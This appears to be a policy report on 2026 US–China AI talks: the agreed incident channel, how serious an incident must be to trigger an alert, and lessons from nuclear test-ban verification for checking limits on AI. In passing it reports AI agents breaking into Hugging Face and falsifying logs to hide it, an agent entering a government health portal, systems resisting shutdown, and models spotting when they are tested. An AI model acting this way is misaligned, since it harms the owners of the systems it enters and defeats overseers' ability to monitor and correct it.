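Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September, and this time the US and Chinese accounts largely matched. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also reported such a dialogue, with the next round in November, and a channel for AI-related incidents. China's own statement was a single page with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

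The accounts differed over what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" means fake. Xinhua continued to use "artificial intelligence". The difference could matter because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human. If a future agreement covered only "SI incidents", a government could argue that an ordinary AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers did not count.

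The presidents also seemed to want different things. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he and China both wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". At the White House, Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control". In May his ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had urged both countries to "check brakes before setting off". After the summit Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said that China wanted to stop American progress, that the United States was at least a year ahead, and that he did not want to open up its technology.

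The two governments could agree on an incident channel anyway because it does not require a common aim. Even a government that wants to win the AI race has reasons to learn quickly that the other side's AI agent has escaped. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. That could matter for AI too, because Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has warned that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

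### Eight weeks to Shenzhen

Officials were busier after the Washington meeting than after the Beijing one. They met in person and online to discuss the agenda, participants and topics of the next AI round, according to UDN, and scheduled it for 27 November. Not every published account of their contacts mentions AI. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), on a 6 November call between He, Bessent and the American trade representative, reports serious Chinese concern about new American trade restrictions but does not mention AI.

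Bessent set out the American plans in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command, and he repeated that they would create a direct channel for serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

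On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to the most advanced AI chips. Chinese companies that cannot buy these chips can rent time on them in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new rules.

Commynes had warned of this kind of mishap, but the meeting went ahead and both sides described it warmly. China also complained about American restrictions at Geneva in 2024 and on the call of 6 November. The restrictions have clearly harmed the relationship, but the Shenzhen meeting suggests they do not prevent talks when both presidents want them. If so, chip controls are probably not the only reason the first dialogue lapsed.

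### What Bessent and Xinhua reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He counted this among the trip's main achievements.

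In the Chinese account, given in Global Times (2026) and based on Xinhua's report, Xi called on both countries to communicate more about AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account does not mention military decisions or any new agreement on AI. In Washington, Xi had used much the same words about human control. Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific agreement, or China may have chosen not to publicise one. Until China confirms the understanding or the two governments publish a text, it is safest to treat the understanding as one side's description of a conversation.

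Bessent's wording also shifted during the interview, from "any military decisions" to "major military actions" and finally to "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing which vehicle to hit. The last might cover only the order that starts a campaign, after which drones could select targets without human involvement.

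"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the 2024 nuclear statement. An officer who has ten seconds to approve each target a computer suggests is involved, but may not control much. But the understanding would extend well beyond nuclear weapons, to areas where armed forces have much stronger reasons to automate. If the two countries gave it a definite meaning, it would therefore require more of both than the 2024 statement did.

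### Did they agree on "minimum guardrails"?

The available evidence does not show that Trump and Xi agreed on a set of rules for AI. On the day of the meeting, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety, a phrase that suggests such rules.

The next day, Trump used a similar word for something the two governments would do later, telling reporters, "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had announced what the guardrails would look like, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply. The Chinese account does not mention guardrails. BigGo also reported an agreement to maintain the trade truce, whereas Reuters expected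 that question to wait for the presidents' next meeting, so BigGo seems to have reported more than one unresolved matter as settled.

The evidence supports, at most, an intention to negotiate. Even that was a change for Trump, who had said in September that he would not slow AI development and had long argued that regulation would help China. Now he said the technology "may be too super". A series of technology outages in the United States had just led him to replace the White House's cyber director, which may help explain the new tone.

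### An alert channel without a threshold

The incident channel was the most concrete result of the three meetings, but in mid-November it still existed only on paper. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent's speech did not make clear whether the channel was working. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not explain how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

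Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had different ideas about which incidents would trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, suggested that an alert might follow whenever an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

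Two incidents show how much these tests differ. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide it. That incident would have met Triolo's test, so Washington would have had to tell Beijing about a breach at an American company, but it probably would not have met Chan's. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. Read literally, Triolo's test would not cover this, because the portal was in neither the United States nor China, although Beijing would surely have wanted to know that such agents were breaking into government systems.

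A low threshold also has drawbacks. With every alert, a government reveals to its rival that a laboratory lost control of a model, and perhaps how. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. If officials had to report every unauthorised login, they would probably start looking for excuses not to report.

Tracing an alert from beginning to end reveals the other gaps. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent escapes on a Friday night and starts copying itself onto rented servers in Virginia.

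1. The company has to tell its own government. Triolo thought both countries would first need domestic rules that require this.
2. An official has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report, which takes technical judgement and the authority to embarrass a national company.
3. Somebody in Washington has to receive the message and understand it. Triolo suggested technical staff in existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.
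4. The Americans have to do something. They might warn the owners of the servers, ask for the agent's activity logs, or ask the company to shut the model down. Nobody has announced whether China would have to answer such requests.

Bessent also described each side warning the other about its own models. It is unclear whether American engineers could use the channel to ask Beijing about the agent if they noticed it before its developer did. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks, and thought anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. But the engineers might not know for hours whether they were looking at an accident or an attack.

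Washington and Moscow signed a memorandum in June 1963 that specified the cable route and equipment for their hotline, and the line opened ten weeks later. An AI channel is harder to design because it needs a threshold for when officials must use it, whereas either leader could use the hotline about anything. Washington and Beijing could at least have named the offices at each end of the AI channel within eight weeks, though it would be unfair to call it a failure so soon.

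### How much was settled before each meeting

Officials had settled little on AI before any of the three meetings, but the amount varied.

| Meeting | Settled beforehand | In both governments' accounts | In the American account only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | AI on the agenda | A dialogue between governments | A focus on non-state actors |
| Washington, September | The dialogue and the channel, in principle | The dialogue and the channel | The term "super intelligence" |
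| Shenzhen, November | Topics for the next round | A general wish for human control | Human involvement in military decisions; future "joint guardrails" |

The two governments' accounts agreed most closely after the one meeting that officials had prepared for with a round of AI talks. In Shenzhen, where the presidents apparently went further by themselves, the accounts differed, as the American and North Korean accounts did after Trump's meetings with Kim Jong Un. Three meetings are too few to support a firm conclusion, but this is what Dean Rusk and other sceptics of personal diplomacy would have expected.

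The record also gives some support to holding meetings early. Official talks on AI have started twice, in 2024 and in 2026, and each time the presidents had met first and told their officials to begin. Nobody revived the talks in between, although the technology was changing fast and Chinese scholars were publicly asking for them to resume. The Beijing meeting achieved what the 2018 Singapore meeting did not, because the officials who followed it up had the authority to agree on something. The early meetings also did little harm, partly because neither president had promised a result on AI.

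### Treaty, talks or nothing on paper

Advice to the two governments before and between the meetings ranged from negotiating a treaty to signing nothing at all.

Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the presidents to negotiate a treaty at the summit. A serious argument for this is that American AI executives have said they would be more cautious if they were not competing with China, and only the two presidents could remove that excuse. But American and Chinese officials had held only one round of talks before the Washington summit, and they had far fewer proposals to draw on than the experts at Reykjavik did. Neither president tried to negotiate a treaty, so Sanders's idea remains untested.

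The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, advised Washington to test whether there was an opening to agree on the pace of AI development. The timing was good. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman scaled back development at OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead as a result. Asking Beijing privately would have had almost no downside and might have shown whether that fear was justified. Trump instead dismissed the idea publicly, though his remarks after Shenzhen suggest he might now be more willing to ask.

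Chris McGuire, a former White House official at the Council on Foreign Relations, favoured targeted talks while the United States kept up its pressure on China. He told a panel that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Talks could still build some confidence and help both governments understand the risks. On this reasoning, chip controls might eventually help diplomacy by making the race look less winnable to Beijing. The controls of 16 November did not stop the Shenzhen meeting, but there is no sign that they led to any concession there.

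Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment recommended starting with narrow measures to reduce risk, and Xiao Qian gave similar advice in China. She called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and wanted the governments to find specific areas of shared interest where both clearly face the danger. Her examples included exchanges on how to evaluate models, parallel exercises, agreed terminology, and communication about incidents. Such measures need little trust, and a government can adopt them without giving up any advantage it cares about.

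The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, advised the United States to talk but sign nothing. That is sensible if Washington cannot check what China does, because a promise would then restrain only the government that keeps its word. The two governments came closest to following this advice, since they announced no signed agreement on AI. The drawback is that unwritten understandings are easy to drop or to remember differently, as the conflicting accounts of Shenzhen show.

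### Reciprocity, as Chinese analysts see it

Chinese analysts mostly welcomed the dialogue but attached conditions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted both sides to exchange incident reports, evaluation methods and results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. She warned that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks the United States defined alone. She also wanted to keep poorer countries involved and to limit the talks to high-risk subjects, so that security did not become a reason to restrict civilian AI or scientific exchange. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

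Reciprocity is fairly easy to arrange for an incident channel, because each side both gives and receives warnings, but it is harder for testing. The leading American developers are ahead, so their test methods reveal more about what the best models can do, and Trump has said he does not want to share that. But if the Americans offered only generalities, China would have little reason to give more. Bessent has also called Chinese models "dangerous" and the American lead the best defence against them, which will not help persuade Beijing that the two sides are meeting as equals.

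Some proposals went further than an exchange. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, wanted to build on the 2024 nuclear statement by bringing in Russia, Britain and France and working out detailed rules for assessing risk. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met during the same November trip but agreed only to continue discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. Five days after Shenzhen, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. That would go well beyond Bessent's plan to exchange good practice, because it would mean discussing duties for companies.

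### Which predictions held up

Triolo correctly predicted in July that the first round would solve no major problems. He also thought officials might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. They have not announced a definition, and the two governments still use different names for the technology. Bessent forecast that talks would start within eight weeks, but they took about two months longer.

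Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News after the Washington summit that competition would make it very difficult for the two countries to take aggressive action together. Other analysts ABC interviewed expected modest steps at most. The outcome in Shenzhen and the new chip rules matched these predictions. Xiao had recommended an incident channel four months before the presidents announced one.

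McGuire made the boldest prediction, that September's limited results might already be close to the most the two governments could agree on. The Shenzhen meeting is consistent with that so far, because it added statements but no published terms. A written text on guardrails, published by both governments, would be stronger evidence against his prediction than agreed terms for the incident channel, because they had already promised the channel. They had two early chances to begin such a text, at the AI round scheduled for 27 November and at the Trump–Xi meeting planned for the G20 in December.

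## What technical work should be finished before leaders meet?

Before leaders can sign a commitment that other governments can check, experts need to agree on a shared account of the danger, set clear definitions and thresholds, find a way to detect cheating, and develop procedures that work in practice. Leaders can open negotiations with only the shared account, but they need all four to adopt a binding limit. By late 2026, AI experts had made substantial progress only on the first.

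### One commitment, four tasks

Suppose several governments want to promise to report any AI agent that escapes its test environment, the closed-off computer system where a developer tests it. Leaders could sign that one-sentence promise tomorrow, but each technical task would reveal a different disagreement about what the promise means.

*A shared account of the risks* determines what governments want the reports for. After the Hugging Face breach, nobody can seriously deny that escapes happen, but governments could still disagree about why. A government that blames careless engineers will want reports that help companies build better test environments, while one that thinks capable agents tend to look for a way out will want to know quickly what the model was trying to do. Leaders can sign a statement of concern without settling this disagreement, but officials have to settle it to design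 the reporting form.

*Definitions and thresholds* determine how much each country has to report. An agent might use an internet connection left open by mistake, persuade an employee to give it a password, or reach another machine inside the same company. Suppose a large developer finds 200 cases a year of an agent reaching a computer it was not supposed to reach. In ten of them the agent left the company's network, and in one it damaged somebody else's system. Depending on the agreement's wording, the developer would have to file 200 reports, ten, or one. Leaders should know which before signing, because a rival could learn a great deal about how the company works from 200 reports.

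*Means of verification* determine how far a leader can trust the other side's silence. Inspectors could not rely on an agent's activity logs alone, since the Hugging Face agents falsified logs. Experts would have to design records that an agent cannot alter, and governments would have to agree on who may read them. Without both, leaders can still sign the promise, but they would be unwise to give up anything valuable in return.

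*Tested procedures* show whether officials can do what the text requires. Two governments could send a mock alert on a Saturday night, without warning the staff on duty, and time each step. The trial might take 60 hours when the text allows 24, because company lawyers spent a day deciding whether the event had to be reported. Leaders would then have to choose between a longer limit and a simpler definition of a reportable event. The US–China incident channel is an obvious candidate for such a trial.

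A trial cannot show whether a government will want to answer in a real crisis. After a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a telephone crisis line. The Chinese military did not connect the call, as the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel recalled in ChinaTalk in September 2026.

### The Conference of Experts, 1958

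Talks on a nuclear test ban began with scientists. By 1958 radioactive fallout had alarmed the public, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were considering a ban on tests. In April President Eisenhower proposed that experts meet to study how to detect violations. Khrushchev first refused, arguing that a ban was a political matter, not a scientific one, but agreed in May.

The American and Soviet governments never agreed on what the meeting was for. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) traces part of the confusion to Eisenhower's description of such studies as "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The Soviets understood him to mean that a treaty would follow, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible. The Americans sent scientists, with three fairly junior diplomats as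 observers, but the Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. They had the least trouble with detecting explosions in the air and the oceans, which send out sound waves and leave radioactive debris. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Herbert Scoville's account for the CIA, says the Soviets claimed on theoretical grounds that stations could hear explosions from very far away. Three Western scientists spent a night analyzing more than 200 observations of real tests and found much shorter ranges. The Soviets accepted the correction, although on another occasion one of their Nobel laureates suggested that the evidence must be faulty because it conflicted with his theories.

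Underground tests were much harder to detect. The experts had data from only one, an American explosion called Rainier in September 1957. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT, and its vibrations resembled those of a small earthquake. To tell explosions from earthquakes, the experts relied on *first motion*. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every distant station should be upwards. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground at some stations should drop first.

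The experts wanted a clear first motion from at least five stations for each event, so the size of the network depended on how small an explosion governments wanted to identify. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events as small as one kiloton would take about 650. Sir William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts, enough to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Both sides accepted his plan, which would leave 20 to 100 suspicious events a year at that size. Inspectors might have to visit the sites of those events.

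The Soviets gave up more than the Americans had expected. By Scoville's account, they accepted 15 to 20 control posts on their own territory, each with at least 30 specialists, and occasional flights with foreign observers on board to collect debris. They also accepted inspections in principle, but the experts did not settle who could order one. The West wanted every unidentified event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with every member holding a veto.

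The scientists finished their conference in less than eight weeks. As soon as it ended, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban based on their report, in a statement that the American Presidency Project reproduces. Formal talks opened on 31 October.

### New data and a partial ban

That same October the United States held another series of nuclear tests, Hardtack II. Two of the underground explosions gave useful seismic data and seemed to shake the ground less than the experts had assumed from Rainier. Many more earthquakes would therefore look like a five-kiloton explosion. James Fisk, who had led the American scientists in Geneva, told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than the old, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. In January 1959 the Americans told Tsarapkin that the agreed network could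 reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons.

Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, then estimated that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, where the experts had expected 20 to 100. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. The Soviets refused to consider the Hardtack data because the instruments were not the ones agreed on in Geneva. They also asked why a government that wanted a treaty was paying people to work out how to break it. The complaint is understandable, but verification experts have to work out how a treaty could be broken. A second group of experts met in late 1959 and could not agree on a joint statement, so the three delegations attached separate ones.

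Negotiators tried to get around the problem with a threshold. In February 1960 the Americans proposed a ban on underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which they thought meant about 20 kilotons. The Soviets accepted the figure on condition that everyone also paused smaller tests. But the strength of a test's seismic signal depends on the rock around it. Richards and Zavales report that magnitude 4.75 later proved to mean about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only about 2.5 at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. A rule that looked equal would therefore have restricted the Soviet Union much more than the United States.

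The two sides also bargained over how many inspections to allow on Soviet territory each year. By early 1963 the Americans had come down from 20 to between eight and ten, and the Soviets were offering two or three. That July the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and agreed in ten days to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty has no verification system, because each government could already detect such tests from outside the other's territory.

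The pessimists of 1959 were wrong. Romney had expected 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China alone that could be confused with nuclear tests, but the true number was about zero. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network, which would have let them do far better. In the three decades after the partial ban, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

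Better science might not have produced a full nuclear test ban. Kennedy probably lacked the votes for one in the Senate, even if the Soviets had accepted more inspections. But the experts weakened their own position by basing their conclusions on one explosion and not agreeing in advance what to do if the next one gave a different result. When it did, the Soviets could dismiss the new data as a trick, and American opponents of a ban could call the first report a blunder.

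### A long rehearsal and a joint experiment

Scientists tested their plans for monitoring a complete nuclear test ban before diplomats needed them. The Group of Scientific Experts met in Geneva from 1976 to 1996 to design the monitoring system. More than 50 countries took part, and every report needed unanimous agreement. North and Stead describe three trial runs in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*. In the first, in 1984, the scientists exchanged readings over a telex network belonging to the world's weather services. In the second, they sent data to centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, and found it so hard to reconcile the four sets of results that they recommended a single centre. They probably could not have learned this from a design on paper.

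The third trial began running every day in January 1995 and became the basis of the monitoring system in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty provides for 170 seismic stations, about as many as Penney had proposed 38 years earlier. Because of this preparation, diplomats had a working system to adopt when politics improved at the end of the Cold War. But the preparation could not make governments ratify the treaty, which has still not entered into force because it lacks ratification by the United States, China, Russia and six other countries.

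The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 happened in a different order, with the technical work coming after leaders had signed the treaty. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure an explosion, and for years neither ratified the agreement. In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. At the Washington summit that December, the two governments agreed to set off one bomb at each country's test site and let both teams measure both explosions, according to a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988). The explosions took place in August and September 1988, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

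Leaders can therefore meet before verification is ready and order the work themselves. The experiment could begin within a year of the summit because the laboratories had specialists who already knew the problem. The overnight working group at Reykjavik also had such specialists.

### What AI experts have agreed on so far

The shared account of the risks is the most advanced part of this work. The Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report series, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second report, published in February 2026. Twenty-nine countries, including China, each nominated an adviser, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States did not, though many American researchers and companies took part. The advisers gave only technical comments, and the report contains no policy recommendations. The scientists in Geneva in 1958 negotiated for their governments,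 but nominating an adviser to this report did not commit a government to any of its findings.

The UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers more topics. Its July 2026 *Preliminary Report* assesses seven areas, from economics to child safety, and warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. According to the news outlet Rudaw, the report found no scientific guarantee that AI will stay under human control and said that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. The research institute Mila reports that the co-chairs called it a common baseline for governments. Yoshua Bengio leads one of these two projects and co-chairs the other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be. The UN panel's members also serve in a personal capacity. The panel's next report is due before the UN dialogue in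 New York in May 2027.

Definitions are less advanced. The ministers who met in Seoul in 2024 hoped to propose thresholds for severe risk by the next summit, but did not. Many rules instead use the amount of computing used to train a model. The most common threshold is 10²⁶ operations, though the EU chose 10²⁵. Computing is only a stand-in for danger, much as seismic magnitude was for the size of a bomb. If developers learn each year to produce the same abilities with half the computing, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years. It would then fall below the 10²⁶ threshold while being just as dangerous.

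Ambiguous terms also cause problems. Xi Jinping has called for AI that is "secure and controllable", and Kimmel points out that phrases like this can mean protecting users or protecting a country's own technology industry from foreigners. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, suggest that experts from different countries write glossaries together, partly because writing them would itself be a form of cooperation.

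Government institutes in the network that grew out of the Seoul summit have run at least three joint testing exercises on AI models since 2024. They learned that small differences in how each institute set up a test could change the score. China was not one of the network's founding members. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, so even with careful procedure, two governments could run the same test, get the same reassuring result, and both be misled.

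### What unofficial dialogues can contribute

Experts outside government in the US and China have talked to each other more often than officials have. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a six-day trip they took to Shanghai and Beijing to discuss loss of control. They went in April 2026, shortly before the first of that year's Trump–Xi meetings. Kelly, a former White House official, presented a method from intelligence work for spotting warning signs before a crisis. A list of such signs that both countries accepted would be a good start on setting a threshold for alerts. The three concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue, though they were judging their own trip, and the presidents had already put AI on their agenda.

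Former American officials who have negotiated with China expect less from such talks than people who have taken part in unofficial dialogues. Kimmel asked seven of these officials and six dialogue participants to rate 12 possible topics for government talks. The officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The dialogue participants were more optimistic about nearly everything. The 13 respondents were Kimmel's contacts and referrals, not a representative sample, but the gap makes sense because an official needs a text that several ministries will approve, while a scientist can reach an informal agreement with a Chinese colleague.

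When Kimmel combined feasibility with importance, AI's role in chemical, biological and nuclear threats ranked near the top, along with misuse by non-state actors. Both governments fear these dangers, and experts can discuss them in technical terms, so a first official working group could reasonably start with them.

### Can anyone verify a limit on AI training?

Research on verification concentrates on chips, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of them and only a few companies can make them. Belfield (2024) proposes a sequence of checks in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Governments would give every advanced chip an identity number and keep a register of owners. Large data centres would report how they use their chips. Auditors would send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip busy with an undeclared training run would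 answer too late. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what work it was doing.

Random checks can detect violations even when auditors inspect only a small share of chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips, and a company secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden training run. An auditor who checks 300 chips at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10,000, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But if the company had kept its 10,000 chips off the register, the chance of finding one would be zero, however many registered chips the auditor checked. Random checks therefore depend on a complete register, and smugglers have already moved many advanced chips around American export controls.

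In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could compare the snapshots with the developer's own record of the run. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and several co-authors described six layers of checks, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. They acknowledged that nobody had yet built or thoroughly tested many of these technologies. All these schemes assume that dangerous models will keep needing enormous computing power. Belfield concedes that better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, would weaken the case for such schemes.

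The following table gives a rough judgement of what one government could check about another at the end of 2026.

| Commitment | Could others check it now? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish safety policies | Yes | Nothing, though a published policy may not describe conduct |
| A national institute tests models before release | Partly, from release dates and the institute's statements | Access to the institute's records |
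| Build no data centre above a given size | Mostly, from satellite images and power supply | A way to find many small sites working together |
| Report every escaped agent | Only if a victim or employee speaks out | Logs that agents cannot alter, and inspectors to read them |
| Train no model above a computing limit | Not reliably between rivals | A complete chip register and tested monitoring devices |
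| Build no model with a given dangerous ability | No | Access to unreleased models, and tests that models cannot recognise |

Leaders could agree today on a numerical limit on AI training, but they could not be confident that others were keeping to it. The United States and the Soviet Union had roughly the same problem when they limited the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974.

### Delay, secrets and politics dressed as science

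Governments can use technical talks to put off a decision. Kimmel notes that long negotiations leave things as they are, which one side may want, and that both sides may have reasons to talk and do nothing. From late 1958 until 1961, the nuclear powers negotiating in Geneva all stopped testing, which limited what any of them could gain by stalling. Even then, the Soviet Union ended the pause with a huge series of tests that it had obviously been preparing for some time. AI developers are unlikely to stop work while experts confer, so a country that is ahead, or catching up, can gain from every month of talk. The best protection is to give the experts a narrow question and a date by which they must report, even if only to say that they disagree. The separate statements of 1959 were a poor result, but they showed each government where the dispute lay.

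Secrecy is a harder problem. Guest and colleagues warn that safety dialogues can spread knowledge of how to build more powerful AI, and that companies may keep their staff away as a result. They advise organisers to ban technical specifics and discuss only general concepts. This works for discussing risks, but people who design inspections need specifics. Some arrangements, such as Belfield's puzzles for chips, limit what an inspector sees. The Soviets set similar limits in 1958, when they accepted flights over their territory on condition that they supplied the aircraft and the route was fixed beforehand.

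Scientists can also end up making political decisions. Before the Geneva conference, an American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe judged that a test ban carried small risks and large political advantages, although none of its members were diplomats or political scientists. Richards and Zavales rightly treat how well a network detects explosions as a technical question and whether that is good enough as a political one. Suppose experts find that inspectors would discover 30% of hidden agent escapes. If a government hid five escapes in a year, and each discovery was independent of the others, the inspectors would have an 83% chance of catching it at least once. Experts can estimate both figures, but only leaders can decide whether an 83% chance of exposure would deter the other government, and how much they would lose if it did not.

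AI may also change faster than experts can agree. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) explains that Bengio's team added interim updates because its members thought one report a year was too slow. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By December, the leading models often finished tasks that take a day or more. A threshold based on the February figure would have been out of date by then, although "often" is a looser standard than "reliably".

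Bengio and colleagues call the resulting choice an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, and governments that wait for proof may act too late. One solution is for leaders to sign an agreement that sets out the duty and the procedure, with the numbers in an annex that experts revise on fixed dates. An agreement to report escaped agents would then stay in force even if the definition of an escape changed. But a tighter definition would burden some countries more than others, and each country would probably want a veto over revisions, just as the Soviet Union wanted one over inspections. Leaders would have to decide for themselves whether to allow vetoes.

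### Promises that need little checking

Some commitments need hardly any verification because nobody gains much by breaking them. Governments don't need inspectors to name the offices that will receive alerts, run a mock incident, or agree on a glossary. If they fix flaws in open-source software together, anyone can see the corrected code. Officials could prepare most of these commitments in a few weeks. However, such agreements are shallow in the sense that Downs and his co-authors use the term.

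The partial test ban shows that governments can accept stricter limits when compliance is easy to check. It required the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to move all their nuclear tests underground, and it needed no inspectors because a test in the open air was impossible to hide. The closest equivalent for AI might be a promise to stop companies from releasing models for public download if they fail an agreed test for helping people make biological weapons. Everyone could see such a release, and any government's institute could download a suspect model and test it.

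This promise needs more preparation than a glossary because experts would still have to agree on the test. Companies could still build the same models in private, just as the 1963 treaty let governments keep testing nuclear weapons underground. The promise would also restrict China more than the United States because Chinese companies publish the strongest downloadable models, so Beijing would probably ask for something in return.

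## How could the summits planned for 2027 be timed?

Leaders could most usefully aim to adopt an agreement on frontier AI at the G20 summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Officials would have almost a year to work out the terms, and Britain, the host, has already said what it wants leaders to sign. The other planned meetings could prepare for that one. But neither the United States nor China has promised to sign anything in Manchester, so the organisers need to decide early what to do if the preparation falls behind.

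### Four meetings in twelve months

| Meeting | Settled by early December 2026 | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| G20 leaders' summit, near Miami, 14–15 December 2026 | A non-binding text on technology policy, ready for leaders to adopt | How other leaders respond to Britain's plans for 2027 |
| UN Global Dialogue, New York, May 2027 | A forum open to every UN member, and a scientific report due beforehand | Whether the exchange of views leads to any negotiation |
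| AI summit, Geneva, 2027 | The host | What, if anything, governments would have to do |
| G20 leaders' summit, Manchester, 27–28 November 2027 | Britain's own aims | Everyone else's agreement, and all the terms |

The text for Miami is the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, which G20 ministers agreed on 2 September. Business Standard reported that the principles call for governments to regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new regulators for it, and consider what is lost by delaying a useful product. Governments should also consider new rules only for problems that existing law does not adequately cover, according to Báo Gia Lai's *G20 thống nhất nguyên tắc định hướng quản lý AI* (2026). China and Russia endorsed the text. Sherpas hold their last meeting from 10 to 12 December, according to The Miami Focal's *Doral Prepares for Final Sherpa Meeting Ahead of G20 Leaders'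 Summit* (2026). Miami is therefore a concluding summit, though the negotiation it concludes was more about promoting technology than controlling it.

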